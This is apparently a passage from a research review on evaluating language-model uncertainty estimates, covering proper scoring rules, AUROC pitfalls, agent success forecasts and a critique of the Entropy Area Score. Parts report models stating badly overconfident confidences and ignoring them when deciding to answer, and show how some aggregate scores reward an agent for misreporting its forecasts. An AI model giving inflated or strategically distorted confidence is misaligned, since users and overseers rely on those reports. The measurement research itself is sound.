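| Sequence probability | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Sequence probability, recalibrated | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

P(IK) behaves like the estimator in the simulation. It has the second-best Brier score of the ten methods here, although its value can't depend on the answer.

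The new metrics also have serious problems. Reversing every confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, leaves all three unchanged, so they can't distinguish a good estimator from its opposite. They also depend on the scale of the confidences. Recalibrating sequence probability left its AUROC unchanged and improved its Brier score, but sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.04 because the confidences moved closer together. Sensitivity also rewards giving different confidences to two different wrong answers, when both should have low confidence.

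Where marks are available, applying the usual metrics within each question is a better test. In the simulation, a third of the base-rate uncertainty of 0.25 comes from differences between questions and two thirds from differences between answers to the same question. The question-only estimator captures all of the first part and none of the second, and its AUROC within any single question is 0.5. This test needs several marked answers per question. Stability and sensitivity can still be a quick check when marks are expensive or unreliable, but they depend on a judging model to decide which answers are equivalent.

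Another proposed criterion is that uncertainty should rise as information is removed. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, Van Buuren (2026) shortened the passages that accompany 400 SQuAD questions and sampled ten answers from GPT-4o-mini at each length. Entropy rose as the passages got shorter, but the share of the most common answer fell too slowly. Among 148 questions selected because the passage mattered, accuracy dropped to 0.05 while this share was still 0.52. Entropy also failed on 41 of the 400 questions, where the model was always right with the full passage but gave a consistent wrong answer without it. For example, when asked what AFC stands for without the passage, it always named an Asian football body instead of the American Football Conference.

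The criterion doesn't hold for every question. The model answered 54 of them correctly with or without the passage, so its confidence didn't need to fall when the passage was removed. A proper scoring rule can handle both these questions and those that depend on the passage, if the test includes shortened passages. A confidence of 0.52 in answers that are right 5 per cent of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.05 for a calibrated confidence.

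### Confidence that people can use

In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 uncertainty methods whose stated purpose was to help users decide when to trust a model. They argue that nobody has shown that improving ECE or the Brier score helps users do this. Of 22 benchmarks commonly used to test such methods, 15 were multiple choice, and only two met three basic conditions: a link to a real task, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard. None of the 22 involved decisions with serious consequences.

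Devic and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This may be because people give advice too little weight, and exaggerated confidence compensates. But an exaggerated number would be wrong for readers who take it at face value and for software that compares it with a threshold. It makes more sense to grade the forecast with a proper rule and test separately how best to display it.

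In theory, calibration may also not be enough because the user may know things that the model doesn't, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 90 per cent of the time when the user finds them plausible and 50 per cent of the time when the user doubts them, and the two groups are the same size. The confidence is calibrated overall but wrong in both groups. Reporting 0.9 and 0.5 would improve the Brier score by 0.04, so a proper rule rewards using the user's opinion if the software has access to it.

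Devic and colleagues want experiments that compare people who receive advice with uncertainty, people who receive advice without it, and people who receive no advice. Researchers could ask the participants for probabilities and calculate Brier scores from them. Comparing the groups' scores would measure how much the advice helped, which no score computed from the model's confidence alone can do. Human studies are slow and expensive, and Devic and colleagues accept that current benchmarks are cheaper. They show only that there is a lack of evidence that better Brier scores help users, so better scores may still help.

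### Whether models act on their own confidence

Even an accurate confidence may have no effect on what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, mostly from 2025, that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored 0. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected value of $c - (1-c)\lambda$, so the model should answer only if

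$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

For a penalty of 10, the threshold is 0.91. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's choices followed this rule, given the confidence it stated. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's choices did so only 26 per cent of the time. The models rarely abstained even when the penalty was 100, and telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

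The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidences. GPT-5-mini's average reward, divided by $1+\lambda$, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but all stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The models had therefore stated confidences that were much too high, as well as failing to use them. A proper scoring rule does detect this overconfidence. When the rule is applied this way and every threshold between 0 and 1 counts equally, the average scaled reward is half the accuracy minus half the Brier score.

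Other evidence suggests that models do use their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the other predictors they tested, such as how much relevant text a search could retrieve. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a direction associated with high confidence to the internal activations reduced abstention, and adding the opposite direction increased it.

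The two findings are compatible because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident and still use a threshold that is far too low. Kumaran and colleagues also gave models an explicit confidence threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues made them work it out from the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions, much like the models in the other study. A proper score for the confidence is enough when software makes the decision, but researchers also have to test the model's decisions when it decides for itself.

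### Forecasts during a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, and a user may want to intervene before then. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score the forecasts an agent makes during the task. At each step $t$, the agent reports a probability $F_t$ that the task will eventually succeed. The true probability, $q_t$, is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued many times from that point. This probability can rise after a useful discovery and fall after a mistake.

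Their Trajectory Proper Score applies an ordinary proper rule at every step and adds up the results. Written as a penalty, with $Y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \ell(F_t, Y).$$

The weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance. Let $q_t$ be the true probability at step $t$ given what has happened so far. Because the rule is strictly proper, reporting $q_t$ gives a lower expected penalty at that step than any other report. The total is a sum of these penalties with positive weights, so the only way to minimise its expected value is to report $q_t$ at every step.

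Other methods first reduce the forecasts to one number. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.5 at the first step and then becomes either 0.7 or 0.3.

- Last forecast: the Brier score depends only on the second report, so the first can be anything.
- Average forecast: honest reports average 0.6 or 0.4. If the agent reports 0.9 or 0.1 at the second step, the average becomes 0.7 or 0.3, and the expected Brier score improves by 0.01.
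- Lowest forecast: honest reports give 0.5 or 0.3. Reporting 1 at the first step changes this to 0.7 or 0.3, which also improves the score.

Applying ECE to any of these numbers adds its usual weakness for constant forecasts.

The guarantee can fail with Raghu and colleagues' default weights. These give early steps more influence, but they also depend on the length of the run, which may be related to success. The first step has a weight of 1 in a one-step run and 1/2 in a three-step run. If an agent is equally likely to succeed after one step or fail after three, the honest first forecast is 0.5, but the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67$. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem.

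Many runs also reach a step limit before anyone knows the outcome. The exact version of the score averages the penalties for success and failure, weighting each by its probability from the stopping point. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by continuing the run many times from that point. The simple version counts every unfinished run as a failure, so it rewards forecasts of success within the limit instead of eventual success. Those forecasts may be more useful to a user who has the same limit. Both versions assume that stopping a run provides no further information about its outcome. A fixed limit can satisfy this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they look bad violates it.

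Raghu and colleagues tested the score with one model, Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidences on 201 customer-service tasks were mostly 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibration changed AUROC by only 0.01 but reduced the log penalty by 5.67 nats. The size of the drop depends on how the calculation caps confidences of 1.00, which would otherwise get an infinite penalty when a run failed. After recalibration, the forecasts scored only 0.008 nats better than always forecasting the base rate. That small gain is consistent with Oh and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, where two other models' stated confidence predicted success with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69.

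On an online shopping benchmark, 145 of the 308 runs in the analysis reached the step limit. Counting these unfinished runs as failures lowered the average log penalty from 0.816 to 0.657, even though the forecasts hadn't improved. The penalty fell because most of the confidences were low, and a low confidence receives only a mild penalty when the run counts as a failure. The researchers had excluded another 192 runs that ended because the agent produced output the software couldn't read, which a user would probably regard as failures.

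### Questions with several right answers

If a question has 20 equally good answers and a model gives each with probability 1/20, the entropy of its answers is $\log 20 = 3.0$ nats, even though the model is never wrong. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Don't You Know?* with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepted more than one answer. The third left out information needed to answer it, so the judge marked a response correct only if it asked for clarification.

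They tested 16 scores on five models, using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random.

| Score | Single answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse on questions with several right answers and on unclear questions, but for opposite reasons. When a question had several right answers, uncertainty rose even if the model was right. When a question was unclear, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so uncertainty was too low. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports a steeper decline, to nearly random performance on ambiguous questions.

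The spread of a model's answers depends on how many valid answers a question has and how many of them the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) finds that larger, more capable models tend to give more of the valid answers. A better model can therefore have higher entropy on questions with several valid answers.

This problem comes from using spread as a sign of error, not from proper scoring rules. If the grader accepts every valid answer, a model that correctly names a desert animal can report a confidence near 1 and get an excellent Brier score. Recalibrating entropy alone can't produce that confidence, because the same entropy may reflect ignorance on one question and several valid answers on another. A recalibration map that also uses ambiguity could separate the two cases. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding an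 ambiguity signal improved error prediction across models and datasets, even when the signal was itself predicted.

### Agreement between words and samples

Some researchers want a model's wording to match its own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is true. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into $N$ assertions. For each assertion $A_n$, it compares how decisive the wording sounds, $\text{dec}(A_n)$, with how consistently the model's sampled responses support it, $\text{conf}(A_n)$:

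$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|.$$

A model that always gives the same answer and sounds certain gets a perfect score, even if the answer is a misconception. To avoid rewarding models just for being consistent, researchers average the score evenly over levels of sampled confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on this version.

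If confidence levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that hedges everything at 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75 on the metric, even though its hedging carries no information. The leading models score lower than that. Papers that use the metric usually treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain but too low for one that always hedges at 0.5.

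A Brier score calculated from whether answers are true doesn't measure whether the confidence expressed in a model's wording matches how often its samples agree with the assertion. To measure that, researchers can use a different yes-or-no outcome, whether a fresh sample agrees with the assertion. The score remains proper, and always reporting 0.5 gives a natural baseline of 0.25.

### When the log and Brier scores disagree

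Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Forecaster A gives each answer a confidence of 0.99, and forecaster B gives each 0.7.

| | Forecaster A (0.99) | Forecaster B (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.098 | 0.130 |
| Log score | 0.470 | 0.441 |

The Brier score favours A because 0.99 is closer to 0.9 than 0.7 is, but the log score favours B because it penalises A heavily for the ten mistakes.

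Recalibration would turn both forecasts into 0.9, but proper scoring rules can still rank calibrated forecasters differently. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right. One calibrated forecaster gives half of the answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Another gives 16 of the right answers a confidence of 1, 16 of the wrong answers 0, and the remaining 68 answers 0.5. The first forecaster has the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.17), but the second has the better log score (0.47 against 0.50).

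Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, notes that there is no clear general criterion for preferring one proper rule to another. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the choice a value judgment about how different probabilities compare. For a particular user, though, the costs of mistakes can settle it. In the first example, suppose a user accepts answers above a threshold $c$, losing $c$ for each wrong answer accepted and $1-c$ for each right answer rejected. The average losses are:

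| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one | Threshold | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 19 times as high | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

At both thresholds, this user accepts everything with A and rejects everything with B. Someone checking trivia answers might use the lower threshold, and someone checking drug doses the higher one. The Brier and log scores weight these thresholds differently, so they can rank forecasts differently, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out.

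If every user has the same known threshold, researchers can report the loss at that threshold. This loss is proper but checks only whether each confidence is on the correct side of the threshold. If thresholds vary, researchers can choose a strictly proper rule that emphasises the likely range. Raghu and colleagues use a family of rules that weights each threshold $c$ by $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the Brier score, up to scaling, and letting both approach zero gives the log score. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$, the weight peaks at a threshold of 0.75, which suits users for whom accepting a wrong answer is about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

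## What should a new metric show before it is used to compare methods?

A new uncertainty score can rank first because of how the answers were graded, because it mostly tracks answer length, or because its developers chose its settings after seeing the results. Most of these explanations are easy to rule out. Some of the requirements below are published recommendations, and others are inferences from the algebra of the scores and from tests that went wrong.

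### Seven requirements for an uncertainty score

1. State the target. A score may be meant to predict wrong answers, claims that a document doesn't support, or how much the answers would vary on repeated runs, and the test has to use the same outcome. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, suggest using token entropy to flag likely hallucinations. Their measurements show only that average entropy rises from 1.70 to 6.33 when they reverse the word order of the preamble to the US Declaration of Independence. They do warn that the tool can't verify correctness.

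2. Compare the score with known measures. Work out what the formula becomes in a simple case, such as answers that fall into clean groups, then compute its rank correlation with the closest older scores on the test questions. If the correlation is almost 1, the new score can't rank answers much better than the old one, whatever its derivation.

3. Include cheap baselines, and answer length in particular. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the length of the answer was among the three best scores in 31 per cent of the tests marked by judging models, more often than perplexity, EigenScore or unnormalised semantic entropy. A new score should beat length on the same answers.

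4. Report a proper score on unseen answers. Recalibrate the score first, then give the Brier or log score, the skill over the base rate, and an interval. *LProp* (2026) follows the first part of this procedure, fitting a logistic map on development data before computing Brier scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a gap in the method, like missing training settings.

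5. Mark the answers in more than one way. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* recommends averaging results over several judges and adding tasks with exact checks. If the winner changes with the marking, the comparison hasn't settled which score is better.

6. Fix the settings before the test. These include the formula's own parameters, the correctness function, the mix of tasks, and whether a high value means more or less uncertainty.

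7. Show a gain when the score joins existing ones. Fit one classifier of correctness with the new score and one without it, and compare them on unseen answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* reports a comparison of this kind for three GPT-4.1 models and four question sets. Its classifiers used the model's own confidence, its record on similar questions, and three scores based on 20 extra answers. Without those three scores, AUROC fell in all 12 combinations, by between 0.016 and 0.137. The extra answers therefore carried information that the cheaper features lacked.

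### Settings chosen after the results

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, show how much one setting can matter when scoring agents that call software tools over many turns. A score based on token probabilities gives one value per turn, so someone has to choose the first, last, lowest or average value. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom customer-service tasks, the probability of the agent's actions predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. No rule worked everywhere. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest value of a length-normalised version gave an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks.

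Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and 21 had intervals entirely below 0.5. A researcher who reversed a score's direction after seeing these results could turn an AUROC of 0.23 into 0.77.

The mix of tasks can also change which score has the higher AUROC. Suppose a score ranks every wrong answer above every right one within a mathematics set and within a trivia set, but gives all the mathematics answers higher values than all the trivia answers. If the sets are the same size and half the answers in each are wrong, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. Half the pairs of one wrong and one right answer come from the same set, and all of these are ordered correctly. The other half compare answers across sets, and only half of these are ordered correctly. Another score with an AUROC of 0.80 within each set and across them would have a higher pooled AUROC, although it does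 worse on both tasks.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved outputs from one 12-billion-parameter model across four tasks. They compared 35 uncertainty scores, which make 595 pairs. They fixed the pairs, the marks, the direction of each score and the data split before computing any comparisons. In the half of the data set aside for confirmation, 66 comparisons reversed under at least one mix of tasks, even though the same score had won within all four tasks.

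Movahhedrad and colleagues acknowledge that the task mixes that cause a reversal need not resemble any real use. Putting each score on a common scale across tasks, using only the other half of the data, removed all 66 reversals. A paper should therefore report results for each task as well as the pooled figure, and state the mix in advance. Task differences are common enough to justify this. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods and found that their effectiveness depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

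### How many questions are enough?

If a share $\hat\theta$ of $N$ independent answers is right, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}.$$

The GPQA-Diamond science test has 198 questions. If a model answers about half of them correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.25/198} = 0.036$. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured accuracy of 0.50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 2,500 questions.

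AUROC is no more precise, even though it averages over thousands of pairs, because the pairs reuse the same answers. With 198 answers, half of them wrong, and an AUROC of 0.75, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.07. If only 20 answers are wrong, the interval widens to roughly ±0.1. Bouchard and Chauhan's test sets had 50 to 200 tasks, and the median half-width of their intervals was 0.10 even after they left out tests with fewer than 20 successes or failures. For this reason, they treat the rankings within each test as descriptive. Many published differences between uncertainty scores are much smaller than 0.10.

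Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. The formula fails when a model gets 15 out of 15 right, because the standard error is then zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with simple Bayesian intervals, runs from 0.80 to 1 in that case.

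Researchers can compare two scores much more precisely by testing them on the same answers, as Müller and colleagues did. Suppose each score's Brier penalty has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 198 answers, and the difference between the two penalties on the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.10. If each score were tested on a separate set of 198 answers, the gap between their average penalties would have a standard error of 0.025. Testing both on the same 198 answers reduces the standard error to 0.007, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.02.

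Related questions reduce precision. If a test has three questions about each passage, and a model always gets all three right or all three wrong, 198 questions provide no more information than 66, and the standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.062. Resampling should draw whole passages in this case, so that related questions stay together. For a recalibrated score, it should also redraw the calibration answers and refit the recalibration map each time, since fitting the map adds error.

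### A worked example: the Entropy Area Score

*Uncertainty Under the Curve* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Entropy Area Score for models that reason at length before they answer. The method interrupts the model throughout its reasoning and measures its uncertainty about the final answer at each point.

1. Let the model write its reasoning and its answer.
2. Cut the text off after token $t$. Append the marker that introduces a final answer, followed by all but the last token of the correct answer.
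3. Compute the Shannon entropy $H_t$, in bits, of the model's distribution over the next token.
4. Repeat this for every position before the last token of the model's answer, which is at position $T$, and add up the results:

$$\text{EAS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} H_t.$$

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so step 2 reveals none of it and $H_t$ measures uncertainty among the options. But if the correct answer is 204 and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, step 2 reveals "20" and the entropy covers only the last digit. Computing the score then requires the correct answer, which a developer has for training data but not for a user's question.

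The Entropy Area Score adds up thousands of measurements of uncertainty about the same answer, so the total isn't the entropy of any distribution. With four answer options, uncertainty about the answer can't exceed 2 bits, but 5,000 positions at 0.66 bits, roughly the average that Zhu and colleagues report, give a score of 3,300. Summed token entropy has a similar formula, but each of its terms measures uncertainty about the next word of the reasoning, so by the chain rule the terms add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole text.

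The score also equals the number of positions multiplied by the average $H_t$, so length is an essential baseline. A text with 1,000 positions and an average of 0.6 bits scores 600, and so does one with 3,000 positions and an average of 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times, and computed the entropy of its answers to each question. They measured how well four quantities correlated with this entropy: the Entropy Area Score, its average per position, perplexity and response length. The Entropy Area Score correlated most strongly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.60. The standard approximation for 198 questions gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.68. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the score's correlation was 0.54 on the same questions. On competition mathematics, the correlations for the two models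 were 0.82 and 0.68.

Zhu and colleagues say they aim to measure how confident a model is in its own answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Answer entropy is a sensible reference for that. None of these figures measures how well the score detects wrong answers, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the score does so. The distinction matters because, in their results, the model never correctly answered 4 of the 60 questions with the lowest answer entropy.

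The other experiment compared ways to choose training examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 mathematics problems, picked at random or by one of three rules, and tested it on 60 questions from two years of a competition. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to random selection for the three best checkpoints (saved versions) of each model.

| Rule for choosing problems | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
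|---|---|---|
| Highest Entropy Area Score | +2.1, +2.3, +1.5 | +1.2, +1.2, +1.3 |
| Longest text | +1.4, +1.5, +1.7 | +0.3, +0.4, +0.7 |
| Low but non-zero success rate in four attempts | −2.5, −3.3, −3.3 | +0.7, +0.8, 0 |

The paper describes the Entropy Area Score as consistently best, but length beat it in one of the six comparisons. The gaps between these two rules are small. A gap of 0.7 points on 60 questions is less than half a question, and averaging over 32 attempts per question doesn't make up for having so few questions. The comparison with success rates is more persuasive, at least for the smaller model. Four attempts give only a crude measure of difficulty. The model got 44 GPQA questions wrong on all four attempts, then got 9 of them right at least once in the next four.

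The next table applies the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Basis | Entropy Area Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | Inference | Met: the spread of the model's answers |
| Comparison with known measures | Inference | Partly met: no comparison with summed token entropy |
| Cheap baselines | Inference | Met: length and perplexity |
| Recalibrated proper score, skill and interval | Calibration: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense; intervals: Bowyer and colleagues; the rest is inference | Not met: correlations and p-values only |
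| Several ways of marking | *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* | Hardly needed: letters and whole numbers allow exact checks |
| Settings fixed in advance | Inference | Not stated |
| Gain in combination | Inference | Not tested |

Researchers could use a proper score without changing the target. They could measure how often two runs agree from the 64 answers, recalibrate the Entropy Area Score to predict that agreement, and compute a Brier score on unseen questions. They could also predict agreement from length and average entropy alone, to see whether multiplying the two improves the prediction.

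The existing evidence supports using the score as a stand-in for answer entropy on reasoning problems with one short answer. Zhu and colleagues exclude code and free text. There isn't enough evidence to rank the score against semantic entropy or a trained probe as a detector of mistakes. The score may also take more computation than the paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues describe the calculation as a single forward pass, but the model has to process the appended text at every position, which is more work than reading off token entropies it has already computed.

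### Four requirements for an evaluation metric

A new evaluation metric needs different evidence, because researchers will use it to judge the scores themselves.

- A proof that it is proper, or an example in which a false report does better than the truth.
- Its values for a constant forecast, a random one and a perfect one. A metric that can't separate these will mislead in less obvious cases.
- Stability when researchers resample the questions or change the number of bins.
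- A case in which choosing by the new metric leads to a better decision than choosing by the Brier or log score. Without one, the older score is enough.

The requirement that a metric be proper comes from *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which also requires that a measure either be purely statistical or correctly account for the costs of mistakes. Of the 32 measures the paper examines, 17 meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither. The other three requirements in the list are inferences, mainly from the failures of expected calibration error.

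Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the forecasts for each outcome, and a measure of clinical benefit at the thresholds doctors would use. They don't include the Brier or log score among their essential measures. Their recommendations work well when the decision is known, as it often is in medicine, but a general comparison of uncertainty scores usually has no decision threshold.

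*ECUAS$_n$* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that can be checked against all four requirements. A system gives an answer and a probability $u$ that it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, rejecting any answer incurs a loss of $\gamma$, and the user rejects whenever $u$ exceeds $\gamma$. The metric is a weighted average of the loss over all values of $\gamma$, and a parameter $n$ sets how much weight low values get. The loss at each fixed $\gamma$ is a proper score, and a weighted average of proper scores is proper, so the metric meets the first requirement.

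For free-text answers, with $e = 1$ if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, the penalties for $n = 0$ and $n = 1$ are

$$u - e\log u \qquad\text{and}\qquad u^2 + 2e(1-u).$$

If $u = 1 - r$, where $r$ is the confidence, the penalty for $n = 1$ is $(1-r)^2$ for a right answer and $1 + r^2$ for a wrong one. This is the Brier penalty plus 1 for each mistake, so the metric equals the Brier score plus the error rate. The published results match this to within rounding. For one model on trivia questions, the Brier score is 0.132, the error rate is 0.251, and the metric is 0.382. When researchers compare uncertainty scores attached to the same answers, this version ranks them exactly as the Brier score does, because the error rate is the same for all of them.

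The next table gives the values for three reference forecasts on a large set of answers, 60 per cent of which are right. The random forecast draws each confidence uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | ECUAS, $n=1$ | ECUAS, $n=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both versions rank the three forecasts correctly, while ECE gives the constant forecast and the perfect one the same score. A perfect forecast still has a loss of 0.40 because the user has to reject the wrong answers and gets nothing in their place.

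That cost makes the metric useful for choosing between systems that give different answers. Suppose one system is right half the time and reports a confidence of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, and another is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 0.9. The first has the better Brier score (0 against 0.09), but with $n = 1$ the second has the better ECUAS (0.19 against 0.50). The second system has a lower expected cost for any user who considers a rejection more than a fifth as bad as a mistake.

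In an example with real data, Estienne and colleagues scored a GPT-2 classifier of news topics relative to a naive forecaster that always reports the class frequencies, so a value of 1 means no improvement. The log score of the classifier's full distribution over topics was 0.81, but its ECUAS with $n = 0$ was 1.005, so a user deciding which answers to accept would have gained nothing on average. Recalibration lowered the ECUAS to 0.71.

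The $n = 0$ version is weakest on stability. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the total penalty, which raises the average by 0.02 on the 455 trivia questions that Estienne and colleagues marked by hand. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the average infinite, as with the log score. Their table for these questions has no intervals, and the result for the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is based on fewer than 30 mistakes. They also note that the metric may not suit users who will set their threshold by trial and error and don't need the confidence to be a probability.
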